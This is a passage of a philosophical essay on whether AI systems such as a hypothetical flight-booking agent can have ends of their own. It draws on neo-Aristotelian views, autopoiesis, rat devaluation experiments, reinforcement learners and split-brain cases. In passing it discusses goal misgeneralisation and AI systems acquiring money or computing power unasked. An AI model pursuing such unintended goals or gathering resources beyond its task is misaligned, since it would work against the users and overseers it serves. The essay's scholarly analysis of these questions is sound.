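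But Oderberg accepts that organs and colonies also work for their own good. An organ takes in nutrients and repairs itself, and an ant colony works for its own survival, though strictly speaking neither has a substantial form. An organism is tightly unified and serves nothing beyond itself, while an organ has only the first of these features and a colony only the second. This matters for the argument against machines because it means that a thing can work for its own good without being a substance. Oderberg can reply that organs and colonies have their ends only because of the organisms they belong to or contain. That may be so, but a theory of what unifies organisms doesn't establish where those ends come from.

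A lichen is a fungus living in close partnership with algae or bacteria. Oderberg regards it as a miniature ecosystem rather than a single organism, because the partners can generally live apart and each reproduces in its own way. He might likewise regard the booking agent as a loose collective at best, because its language model, browser and payment service can all work in other systems. Unlike an ant colony, the booking agent also does nothing to maintain itself. A robot whose parts worked only in that robot would be harder to dismiss for lack of unity.

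### Imposed ends in AI systems

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, applies the view to AI from the standpoint of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval philosopher who built on Aristotle. Tabaczek classifies AI systems as sophisticated aggregates of parts, whose unity is accidental and whose goals come from engineers. Tabaczek calls their goal-directedness "teleonomy", a word the biologist Ernst Mayr used for behaviour directed by a program.

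The word doesn't separate machines from animals, however. Mayr used it for organisms, and Tabaczek quotes his view that an individual's behaviour, so far as it depends on a genetic code, is neither more nor less purposive than a programmed computer's. Tabaczek also allows that new dispositions emerging in an AI system might amount to a rudimentary version of Aristotelian purpose, but he replies that they still derive from principles that engineers introduced. His argument therefore depends entirely on where the goals came from.

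*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) gives a fuller account of how people impose ends on AI systems. Aristotle pointed out that a wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Silicon likewise conducts electricity by its own nature, but has no natural tendency to serve users. People give an AI system its ends through design, training and deployment, and may give it different ends at each stage. The developers may have trained the booking agent to satisfy users, while the company that runs it wants commissions and the traveller wants a cheap fare.

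Fourie also explains how a system can come to pursue goals that nobody specified. Aristotle used the term hypothetical necessity for what an end requires, as a house requires bricks and beams. Similarly, an AI system that has to carry out a long project with limited resources may have to acquire more, whether or not anyone told it to. Fourie concludes that people should expect and manage such goals, because they aren't faults that engineers can simply remove. A goal therefore isn't the machine's own just because nobody asked for it, since on Fourie's account a machine can seek money or computing power unasked and still do so only because of an end that people imposed.

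Crespo (2024), in *Does AI Think?*, holds that natural beings have intrinsic ends and artefacts don't. Crespo adds that human beings can generate new ends and design artefacts to achieve them, which no artefact can do. The point about design no longer holds, since AI systems now routinely write software for particular purposes. Crespo's main argument, in *The Ontology of AI* (2024), is that AI can perform some intellectual activities but can't grasp the essences and causes of things as people do. That would be a reason to deny that machines act as people do, but it wouldn't distinguish them from cats, which presumably don't grasp essences either. Onyeukaziri (2023), in *Action and Agency in Artificial Intelligence*, requires an agent to have both intellect and will, which is similarly too strong a requirement to single out machines.

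Not every neo-Aristotelian relies on imposed ends. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, hold that artefacts have real powers, just as substances do, but deny that a machine could have practical wisdom, the power that enables a person to see what to do when good principles conflict. In one of their examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums but has a chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to hear a favourite band. A nice teenager might insist on keeping the promise, whereas a wise adult can judge that it is acceptable to break this one. Groff and Symons argue that no rule settles all such cases, so nobody could program a machine to settle them, and that training would only teach it to extrapolate from examples.

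This last step is not well supported, because people also acquire judgement partly from examples, and a trained network needn't contain any rule that a programmer could write down. Even if Groff and Symons are right, their conclusion doesn't settle whether an AI can act intentionally, since they grant for the sake of argument that an AI could behave as well as a nice teenager, and teenagers act intentionally.

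### Goals and staying alive

Some biologists and philosophers of biology reach a similar conclusion without substantial forms. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) starts from the fact that living things make themselves. A cell produces its own proteins, fats and nucleic acids, assembles them into working structures, and controls what passes through its membrane so that this production can continue. Biologists call such a system autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making".

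For Jaeger, this gives an organism a first goal that nobody has to assign to it, which is to go on existing. To stay alive, the organism must act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards nutrients and away from toxins. Jaeger thinks such behaviour requires no thought or intention. An algorithm, by contrast, "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". Jaeger expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

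In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set out three conditions for autonomous agency and apply them to language models. An agent must be an individual that its own activity produces and sustains. It must generate its own norms, the standards by which things go well or badly for it. It must also be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, rather than merely respond to them. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own.

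The condition about norms is the most important one here. A toxin is bad for a bacterium whether or not anyone cares about the bacterium. If the booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong Friday, the mistake is bad for the traveller, but it is hard to see how it is bad for the agent. Nothing in the system wears out faster or works less well as a result. Its developers might eventually replace it with a better one, but that would be their response to the mistake. A dairy cow's survival also depends on whether a farmer finds it useful, but the cow still digests its own food and heals its own wounds.

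A candle flame is a possible counterexample. It helps to keep itself going by melting the wax that feeds it and drawing in the air it needs, yet nobody thinks it has goals. Jaeger can answer that a flame doesn't manufacture its own working parts, as a cell does. This excludes the flame but not plants or single cells, and most people wouldn't say that they do anything on purpose. So the theory still has to explain how an organism gets from staying alive to acting intentionally.

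The connection between goals and self-maintenance is clear when a hungry cat stalks a bird, but much less clear when someone spends an afternoon on a crossword or refuses food on principle. Jaeger treats human suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort to bring about. But someone on hunger strike acts as intentionally as anyone, and their end is opposed to their survival. A defender of the connection can say that only a creature that maintains itself could come to have such an end. That may be true of every creature we know, but the definition of a goal doesn't imply it.

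### What makes an end one's own

People might call an end an agent's own because it didn't come from anyone else, because it guides what the agent does, or because achieving it is good for the agent. An end can meet some of these conditions but not others. A human assistant's errand comes from the employer, but it guides the assistant. A smoker's desire for a cigarette guides the smoker but isn't good for them. Reaching light is good for a vine, though the vine doesn't aim at it as a cat aims at a bird.

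The argument against machines needs three premises together. It is plausible that people act intentionally only when an end guides them, and that only something like an organism has ends that are good for it. It is true that the ends of artefacts come from their makers. But the conclusion doesn't follow if "own", in "ends of its own", changes meaning from one premise to the next.

Origin is the easiest to set aside, since a cat's hunger moves the cat even though it came from evolution. The same holds when the origin is deliberate, although a neo-Aristotelian may object that engineers have purposes and evolution doesn't. Shepherds deliberately bred sheepdogs to herd, yet a sheepdog that circles a flock is pursuing an end of its own as much as a wolf is. The breeders' purpose explains why the dog has the urge, but the urge is still the dog's.

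*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) discusses the suspicion that a robot can't act of its own accord because its design completely determines its purpose. Berkich compares this picture of programming to a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk, which a child must replace to change the route. But many machines get information that no programmer gave them. Some sense their surroundings or learn by trial and error, and some programs develop through repeated mutation and selection or write further programs. Such a machine would be like a toy car that cuts its own disks as it meets obstacles.

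Berkich's real example is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they made maps, compared possible routes and chose among them based on slopes and obstacles. Berkich calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort. It is good evidence against the view that designers decide everything a machine does. But a neo-Aristotelian can accept this and still object that the rovers chose only how to reach a destination set by mission control.

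Training makes this reply harder to defend. A programmer who writes a script decides on its steps, but developers who use reinforcement learning only choose what to reward. Fourie cites research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Suppose the cheapest fare came first in every list the booking agent saw in training, and it learned to pursue the first fare instead of the cheapest. On a site that orders fares differently, it might work hard to get an expensive ticket that neither its developers nor the traveller wanted.

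We couldn't say in this case that the system was pursuing its makers' end, because they caused the end but never had it. The end may not belong to the machine either. It could be nobody's, just as a jammed thermostat that leaves a room cold isn't aiming at a cold room. And, like the randomly inhibited computer that O'Brien describes, a system can be independent of its designer without having control. But the case shows that "its end comes from its maker" can mean either that the maker produced the end or that the maker has it, and only the first is true of every trained machine.

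Jaeger objects that, however indirect its training, a language model still has a task people gave it, which is to complete phrases. This objection confuses what training rewards with what the trained system pursues. Evolution favoured cats that left more descendants, but a cat stalking a bird is trying to catch it. Similarly, a network that developers trained to predict text may not be pursuing prediction as a goal when it books a flight. Whether it pursues any goal depends on what now guides its behaviour.

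Cooper, in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, considers another objection, which the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the finality argument. It holds that an AI could never be fully autonomous because it would have no basis for changing the final goal its creator had given it. Cooper regards the objection as inconclusive. Oderberg's view of organisms suggests a better answer. He thinks organisms don't choose their final goals either, so if an unchosen final goal prevented something from having its own ends, organisms such as cats would have none.

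### Robots and football teams

McAdam uses Aristotle's ideas to try to explain how a movement caused by a part can be a movement of the whole, and reaches a conclusion that many Aristotelians would reject. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver carries the ball into the end zone, the team scores. The team has an overall aim and the rules give each player a role in pursuing it, so what the players do in those roles counts as something the team does.

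McAdam thinks robots, like animals, have characteristic ends and parts whose functions depend on those ends. A robot or animal moves itself when the movement comes from a part whose function is to produce behaviour that serves its ends as a whole. In human beings that part is the faculty of desire, which tracks what is good for the person and moves them to pursue it. This account resembles Hyman's integration condition, but McAdam explicitly extends it to things people designed.

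The football team shows that a whole can pursue an end that other people invented, since the team tries to win even though its players didn't invent football. A neo-Aristotelian will say that the team has this aim only because its players have adopted it, and a robot's parts don't adopt aims. So the robot is the harder case for the theory, and its overall end is the function its designers gave it. McAdam counts that function as enough for self-movement, while Feser would call it derivative.

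McAdam's conclusion is also limited to self-movement, the basic power to start and control one's own bodily behaviour. A warehouse robot that steers around a crate may well have this power. But an account of intentional action would also have to include reasons, and a robot might move itself without having any.

### The engineered cat

Suppose biologists assembled a cat from laboratory chemicals, following a design, to catch the mice in their building. The result is exactly like an ordinary cat. It eats, heals, grows bored and stalks mice. It is also an artefact by the usual definition, since people made it deliberately for a purpose.

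If no artefact has ends of its own, this cat never stalks a mouse on purpose, but its kittens, which nobody designed, do. That is very hard to believe. A neo-Aristotelian would do better to say that the biologists helped a substance to exist, just as someone who plants a seed helps a vine to exist. But then being an artefact doesn't by itself exclude having an intrinsic form, and the third premise is false as it stands. It may still be true of tables and computers, but the reason must be how they are organised, not that people made them.

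The reverse case also supports the conclusion that having a maker makes no difference here. If a freak accident produced a perfect copy of the computers that run the booking agent, the copy would have no maker, but neo-Aristotelians would hardly conclude that it had a substantial form. They would call it an aggregate, like the heap of dead vines in Feser's story that happens to dam a stream.

Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act, because intentions require a first-person perspective that no program could produce. Berkich reports that she later held that a dog has a rudimentary perspective of this kind, which is enough for a simple sort of agency. She also denied that artefacts are deficient merely because people make them for a purpose, and pointed to cases that already blur the line between natural and artificial: rats steered through implanted electrodes, microbes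 used as batteries, and viruses engineered to kill cancer cells. She doubted that it mattered which we call them.

Cooper proposes replacing Aristotle's line between artefacts and natural substances with a spectrum, along which AI systems may move towards the natural end as they become more autonomous. Cooper's most striking example is the xenobot, a tiny robot that scientists make from frog cells and that can reproduce. Xenobots show what living matter can do in a new arrangement, so they provide little evidence about software. Cooper also suggests that a fully autonomous AI wouldn't rely on anything else to exist or operate. No present system comes close, because people supply the electricity and replace broken hardware. Still, a spectrum fits the intermediate cases better than a sharp line does.

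Aristotle may not have drawn the line where his followers put it. Most scholars think he denied that artefacts are substances, though they disagree about why. Corkum (2023), in *Aristotle on Artifactual Substances*, argues that he counted them as substances of a less fundamental sort. That alone wouldn't show that machines have ends of their own, since a less fundamental substance might still have only the ends that people gave it.

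### A machine that kept itself going

Apart from the question of origin, the argument depends on its second premise, that only something with an intrinsic form has ends of its own. The most informative test would be a robot that maintained itself by finding its own energy, gathering raw materials, making replacements for its worn parts and repairing the equipment it makes them with. It would fall apart if it stopped. People would have built the first version, but nobody would look after it now.

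Running out of energy would be bad for this robot, much as starving is bad for a cat. The robot would meet Barandiaran and Almendros's condition that an agent must sustain itself through its own activity, and there would be a good case that it generates its own norms. Jaeger might still object that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in a cell the two are inseparable. But a defender of the self-maintenance argument would then have to explain why this separation mattered if the whole robot, including its software, depended on what the robot did. Neo-Aristotelians could still say that the robot lacked a substantial form, but they could no longer support this by pointing to its upkeep, as Feser does with the hammock.

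A robot that maintained itself would show that the argument against artefacts having ends of their own applies only to the machines people have built so far. But a vine also maintains itself without acting intentionally, so to act intentionally the robot would also need something like perception, desire and the ability to act for reasons.

Suppose that the robot ran the booking agent's software, earned money by booking flights and spent it on electricity and spare parts. Like the human assistant who wants to keep the job, it would have a stake in finding the traveller a good flight. But it would use the same information and the same deadline as the original system to reject a flight that landed at one o'clock. On the functional view, either both systems reject the flight intentionally or neither does. A neo-Aristotelian must say that only the robot does so intentionally, because only the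 robot has a stake in the outcome.

The claim that only self-maintaining things can act for ends is difficult to defend, even for some neo-Aristotelians. Thomists believe in angels, which have no bodies to feed or repair, and Tabaczek mentions in passing that one could regard an angel as virtuous. If such a being can act for ends, self-maintenance isn't necessary, and a Thomist has to base the case against artefacts on form alone. Those who base it on biology avoid this problem but have to explain the hunger striker, who acts on purpose against self-maintenance. Their argument gives us good reason to doubt that anything is at stake for the booking agent when it books a flight, but much weaker reason to deny that it could be booking the flight on purpose.

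## Tests of intentional action in animals and learning machines

When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may be doing so to get the food. Alternatively, past rewards may have built up a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so that the rat presses without expecting or wanting anything. In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to distinguish these possibilities. They held that the press is intentional only if it depends on a belief that pressing brings the food and on a desire for that food.

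On the causal view, a belief and a desire of this kind make up a reason. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, but Heyes and Dickinson wanted to settle the matter by experiment, using a standard that some behaviour could fail. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they complain that people are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants. Natural selection makes the problem worse, because well-adapted behaviour looks rational in an animal's usual surroundings whether or not the animal has reasons. Experimenters therefore have to change those surroundings.

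### Changing the value and breaking the link

Psychologists test for the desire with a method called outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat as much of it as it likes or by giving it an injection that makes it ill after eating. The experimenter then gives the lever back but delivers no food, because otherwise the rat could learn to press less from each bad result. Without any food, the rat can press less straight away only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is no longer worth having.

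To test for the belief, the experimenter keeps the food as attractive as before but makes it no longer depend on pressing the lever. Suppose a rat has a 50% chance of food in any minute when it presses and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free food, so that the chance is 50% whether or not the rat presses. Food still accompanies pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that presses because it believes pressing brings food should stop once it notices the change.

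A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Heyes and Dickinson describe an experimenter who trains hungry rats to work for sugar solution and then makes them thirsty, expecting them to want the solution more. If their behaviour doesn't change, it may still be intentional, because thirst may not have made them want the solution more. Dickinson and Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst affects their lever pressing only if they have already tried both sugar solution and dry pellets while thirsty. Rats apparently have to learn what a food is worth to them in a new state.

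### Rats and extra training

In the best-known devaluation experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind free. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to put some rats off the food they had earned and others off the free food. When the rats got the lever back, with no food available, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Nausea alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats seem to have remembered which food the lever produced.

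In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that this sensitivity disappears with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pellets pressed about as much as rats that still liked them. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit and explain it by a direct link between a stimulus and a response. Results vary, and López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite work by Colwill and Triola as evidence against the effect of long training. But damage to different brain regions in rats impairs goal-directed and habitual behaviour separately, which supports the general distinction.

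By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, a rat can begin by pressing a lever intentionally and end by making the same movement unintentionally. People describe their own habits differently. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose, even though she does it without thinking, and she would stop if she learned that the gearbox was broken, at least after a slip or two. The well-trained rat is more like someone who keeps flicking a light switch during a power cut. He knows the light won't come on, so he isn't flicking the switch to get light, but it would be odd to say that his hand merely moved.

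In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill questions the usual contrast between responses governed by associations and purposive actions explained by an agent's reasons, arguing that neither model fits every case and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. If that is right, a rat that fails the devaluation test may still act with a purpose, even without a reason of the belief-and-desire kind.

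### Chicks that chased their food

In the 1980s Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus that moved their food bowl in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast, so running towards the bowl drove it away and walking away brought it closer. The chicks kept running after the food. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that a chick's approach to food does not depend on a belief that approaching will get it the food, since so many failures should have eliminated such a belief.

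The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still reached the bowl about 30% of the time, which may have been enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered with one pigeon's record. A small light had regularly signalled food, and the pigeon had begun to peck at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. Pecking died out because food no longer followed the light. As soon as the bird stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

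The order of events makes this evidence persuasive. Getting food without pecking restored the pigeon's pecking. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, this should have weakened the belief.

The chicks are a less convincing case. People who try to ride a bicycle with reversed steering keep falling off, although they know which way to turn the handlebars. A chick might similarly have been unable to suppress the urge to run at food, whatever it had learned about the bowl. In that case the experiment would show that the chick lacked control rather than belief. Even if chicks don't run to food intentionally, they may do other things intentionally, since the tests apply to one kind of behaviour at a time, not to a whole species.

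Allen and Bekoff also argued that beliefs and desires may affect behaviour in ways these tests miss. Heyes and Dickinson accept this possibility but ask how anyone could then tell that a belief was involved. For example, a bee may have something like a map in its nervous system, but they think we have no evidence that the map represents anything to the bee unless the bee acts in ways that make sense given the map.

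### The search for habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find the same effect in people that Adams had found in rats. They taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and the rest for three, and then had each person eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Afterwards, the people who had practiced for three days distinguished less between the snack they still wanted and the one they didn't.

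Later researchers have mostly failed to repeat Tricomi's result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, including two close copies of Tricomi's. In one copy, people who trained for three days pressed a key 8,642 times on average, and those who trained for one day pressed it 1,897 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted, to a similar extent. In the other copy, the researchers added a task that gave people less than a second to respond. Out of 27 chances for each snack, participants pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

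In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, Pool, Gera and colleagues tested more than 300 people in four laboratories, following a preregistered plan. They found no overall effect of the amount of training on habitual behavior. An exploratory analysis suggested that people under little stress became more habitual with practice, while people under more stress were habitual from the start, but this needs a separate test.

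The contingency test gives the same result. In the three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, pressing a key at first made a reward more likely, then less likely. People who had practised for three days slowed their pressing just as much as people who had practised less.

People do have habits, so these results raise doubts about the method. Participants who know they are in an experiment may pay too much attention for habits to show, or devaluation may often not work. *The evaluation of devaluation* used money instead of snacks, partly because experimenters can't make people eat until a snack has lost its appeal. It argues that incomplete devaluation explains what looked like habits in earlier studies. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* also found no conclusive evidence of habits, and questions whether devaluation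 is a good measure of habit at all.

An animal may keep pressing because it still slightly wants the food or because nothing better is available, so continued pressing is weaker evidence that it had no goal. The evidence that a rat that stops pressing was pressing for the food is just as strong as before.

### Two machines and a lever

Computer scientists can build machines that behave like either kind of rat. Suppose two machines have each learned that pressing a lever yields food with probability 0.9, and that the food has a value of 1. One of them is model-based, which means that it stores what its actions lead to. It keeps the probability and the value as separate numbers and multiplies them whenever it has to decide:

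$$0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

The other machine is model-free. It has learned the average value of pressing the lever from experience and stores only that number, 0.9, with no record of where it came from. Both machines press the lever, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

Now the value of the food falls to 0, and both machines find this out away from the lever. The model-based machine computes 0.9 × 0 = 0 and doesn't press again. The model-free machine still has 0.9 stored for pressing, so it goes on. Its stored value changes only when it presses and gets a disappointing result. Suppose that each time it closes a fifth of the gap between the stored value and the reward it received:

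$$V_{\text{new}} = V + 0.2\,(0 - V)$$

After one press the stored value is 0.72, and after two it is 0.576. If the machine stops once the value drops below 0.1, it will press ten more times for food that is worth nothing to it.

According to *Predictive representations* (2024), some researchers explain the rats' behavior in the same way. They propose that an animal has both systems and uses whichever is more reliable at the time. Stored values take a long time to become accurate, so the model-based system dominates after moderate training and the model-free system after long training.

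The contingency test separates the machines less clearly. If food starts to arrive just as often without a press, the model-based machine must first learn the new probability, and meanwhile the model-free machine can learn that waiting is also worth 0.9. Given enough experience, both machines assign the same value to pressing and waiting.

A machine can also pass the devaluation test without thinking ahead step by step. *Predictive representations* describes a third kind of learner, which stores how often each action eventually leads to each outcome and multiplies this by the outcome's current value. Suppose that pressing a lever turns on a red light, and the light leads to food. If the food loses its value, this learner stops pressing at once, as the model-based machine does. But if it learns, away from the lever, that the light no longer leads to food, it keeps pressing because its stored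 record still links pressing to food. A model-based machine would work through the steps again and stop. Most older animal experiments changed only the value of the food, so they can't show which of these methods the animals used.

The more serious difficulty is that the test is easy to pass. A programmer could write the model-based machine in a few lines, including the multiplication that makes it pass, and hardly anyone would say that the program wants food. Passing is good evidence that a rat has a belief and a desire partly because of other things we know about rats, such as that they get hungry, explore, and treat the same food differently in different states.

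### Butlin on learning and goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) asks what kind of learning makes something an agent in the most basic sense. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which a bird acts when it has learned to eat red pellets because one of its internal states indicates that red pellets are there. Butlin objects that this theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, has learned to answer "panda" because some of its internal states indicate pandas, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

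AlexNet learned to classify images by supervised learning. After each attempt it received the correct answer, and its own answer had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it must learn to do things that bring no reward themselves but make later rewards possible. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs because it has learned which outputs lead to good results over time, in a way that is sensitive to how those outputs affect the situations it faces later.

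By this standard neither lever machine is an agent, because pressing the lever doesn't change the situation. The machine only has to find out how good each option is. But suppose that the lever is behind a panel and that pulling a chain opens the panel. Pulling the chain brings no food, so a machine that cared only about immediate reward would never learn to do it. A common model-free method, Q-learning, solves this by adding the value of the best next action to the immediate reward. If the machine again closes a fifth of the gap each time, the value of pulling changes as follows:

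$$Q(\text{pull}) \leftarrow Q(\text{pull}) + 0.2\,[\,0 + 0.9 - Q(\text{pull})\,]$$

The value the machine assigns to pulling the chain rises from 0 to 0.18 after one pull, to 0.324 after two, and gradually approaches 0.9. The machine comes to pull the chain because doing so gives it access to the lever, and Butlin counts that as agency. A model-based machine that learned the same sequence would also be an agent, but one that used a model supplied by its programmer would not, because it would have learned nothing.

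| Machine | Stops at once when the food loses its value | Agent on Butlin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Lever only, model-based | Yes | No |
| Lever only, model-free | No | No |
| Chain and lever, model-based | Yes | Yes |
| Chain and lever, model-free | No | Yes |
| Chain and lever, model supplied by programmer | Yes | No |

So passing the devaluation test is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency in Butlin's sense. This need not conflict with Heyes and Dickinson's account, since they are defining intentional action and Butlin is defining minimal agency. A model-free machine could have a goal, in that learning has shaped its behaviour towards certain results, without any belief about how its behaviour leads to them.

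Butlin's requirement of a learning history is more controversial. Someone could train a network by supervised learning to copy everything the chain-pulling machine does. Butlin says that the copy isn't an agent, because the usefulness of pulling the chain explains the original's behaviour but played no part in the copy's learning. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not at first be an agent. Many people will sooner reject the theory than accept this conclusion. If the replica pulled a chain to get food, it is hard to see what it would lack at that moment except a past.

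Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that come in degrees instead of drawing a line of this kind. These include assigning expected values to possible actions and learning when results don't match expectations. They are willing to call even a robotic vacuum cleaner a limited sort of agent, so they could presumably say the same of a lever machine.

A goal may also fall short of a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, summarises a later paper in which Butlin uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds. The man sees nothing good about having radios on, and the urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Butlin takes the example to show that a desire must combine with beliefs to produce behaviour and also belong to a set of desires that the agent acquires and revises in ways that tend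 to make them fit together. The value of 1 in the lever machine is as isolated as the urge to turn on radios, whereas a rat's appetite for sugar is affected by hunger, thirst and nausea.

### Split brains and octopus arms

Devaluation tests can show that a belief and a desire are working together, but they don't show whether the whole animal or only a part of it has them. In most animals the answer seems obvious because there is one brain. It is less obvious when the parts of an animal can work separately.

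Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others showed such patients pictures on the left side of a screen, which only the right half of the brain receives. The left half controls speech in most people, so the patients often said they had seen nothing, but they could pick out the object with their left hand. In one case, the right half of a patient's brain received a snowy scene and the left half a picture of a chicken's claw. His left hand chose a picture of a shovel. When the experimenters asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

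Many people concluded that cutting the corpus callosum creates two minds, and perhaps two agents. The evidence now looks more mixed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere on the screen, equally well by speaking or with either hand, but could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto took this to show that the patients had divided perception but remained one person. Critics replied that one half of the brain may cue the other through small movements, or may partly control both hands. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues found that a small remnant of the corpus callosum can be enough to keep the two halves working together, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in how complete the cut was.

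Outside the laboratory, the patients usually behave as a single agent would. Soon after the operation, some find one hand undoing buttons that the other has just fastened, but this usually passes, and they go on to cook, drive and tie their shoes. Their hands do remain unusually independent. Elizabeth Franz and colleagues found that these patients could draw a different shape with each hand at the same time, which most people find very hard, although their hands still moved in sync.

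In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, and that systems need them more as their ways of controlling their behaviour become more complex, because one output may undermine what another is meant to achieve. The patient whose hands worked against each other over the buttons has temporarily lost some of this coherence. Since Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, we don't have to say that one agent became two and then one again.

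The parts of an octopus's nervous system are loosely connected. About two-thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. In 2001, German Sumbre and colleagues showed that an arm disconnected from the brain still extends normally when an experimenter stimulates it. Popular accounts often say that each arm has a mind of its own.

More recent experiments suggest that an octopus's brain has more control over its arms than earlier work indicated. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues built a transparent maze that an octopus could enter with only one arm. The route led out of the water, so the arm couldn't find the food by taste, but octopuses learned to guide it to the compartment where they could see a marker. In 2020 the group reported that octopuses could also learn the correct branch of a maze when they couldn't see the arm and had to rely on what it felt. Researchers now usually think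 that the brain selects the target and the arm controls much of the movement. The arms may also coordinate directly, since anatomists have traced nerve cords that connect them without passing through the brain.

The octopus in the maze meets Hyman's integration condition because its systems work together for its ends, even though its brain doesn't control every bend of the arm. The severed arm doesn't meet the condition, although its movement looks much the same. So the parts of an integrated agent can do a great deal by themselves, as long as information and goals can pass between them.

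### Who accepts the tests

These tests are most useful to the functional view. Devaluation directly tests List's condition of causal control by changing one of the animal's intentional states. The contingency test closely resembles Ward and colleagues' test of intention, since free food nearly guarantees the outcome whatever the rat does. Functional theorists still disagree about the lever machine. Dennett could credit it with a very modest belief, whereas List would probably say the multiplication explains everything it does.

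Causal theorists who allow animals to have simple beliefs can accept the tests too, since Adams and Dickinson provided evidence that a rat's desire for a particular food affects how much it presses a lever. The blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009) attributes a more demanding condition to Kieran Setiya, that an agent acts intentionally only if she believes she is acting for a reason. Lever-pressing could not show that a rat has this belief.

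According to followers of Anscombe, the tests can show what an animal is trying to get but not that it has practical knowledge, since a rat could stop pressing without knowing what it had been doing. Steward describes a related disagreement about rationality. Some philosophers treat it as a set of abilities that crows and other animals can have to some degree. Others, influenced by Aristotle, think that responding to reasons as such transforms a creature's whole way of life, and they don't count success at one task as evidence of rationality.

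Steward's own theory gives a different reason to reject the tests as proof of agency. A computer can pass them by running the model-based learning program, even though each of its steps is determined by the one before, so passing doesn't show that anything was left for the animal to settle. Failing doesn't show that the animal isn't acting, since Steward counts absent-minded scratching as action, and a rat that presses a lever from habit may be acting in the same sense.

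Defenders of the powers view would ask whether the rat as a whole pressed the lever, and experiments on divided brains and octopus arms address that question more directly than devaluation experiments do. Neo-Aristotelians would add that sugar is good for a hungry rat, while the lever machine's food has a value of 1 only because someone assigned it that value.

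## Whether an AI system is one integrated agent

A rat that presses a lever is easy to identify as the candidate agent because it has one body and one brain. When the booking agent buys a ticket to Lisbon, it is much less obvious what bought it. It could be the trained weights (the numbers a network learns in training) or the chips that run them. It could also be the single conversation, the helpful character that developers trained the model to play, or the whole loop of model, tools and memory. One of these may meet a condition on agency that another fails, so we have to choose a candidate before applying the condition.

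David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) asks a similar question about chatbots. Setting aside whether they really have minds, Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, and he argues that the systems people talk to are at least quasi-agents. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists his requirements for whatever we are talking to. It should itself process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system. Its beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones it appears to have. An AI system that books flights should presumably meet the same requirements.

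### Weights, chips and conversations

The same weights serve every customer. Suppose two travellers ask for the last seat on the same flight. If the weights were the agent, a single agent would be trying to get the seat for each of them at the other's expense. The weights also stay fixed during a task, whereas the booking agent changes in some way when it reads that the cheapest fare has sold out. For similar reasons, Chalmers denies that the weights are the agent. He adds that a model is strictly an abstract function, which might never run on any computer.

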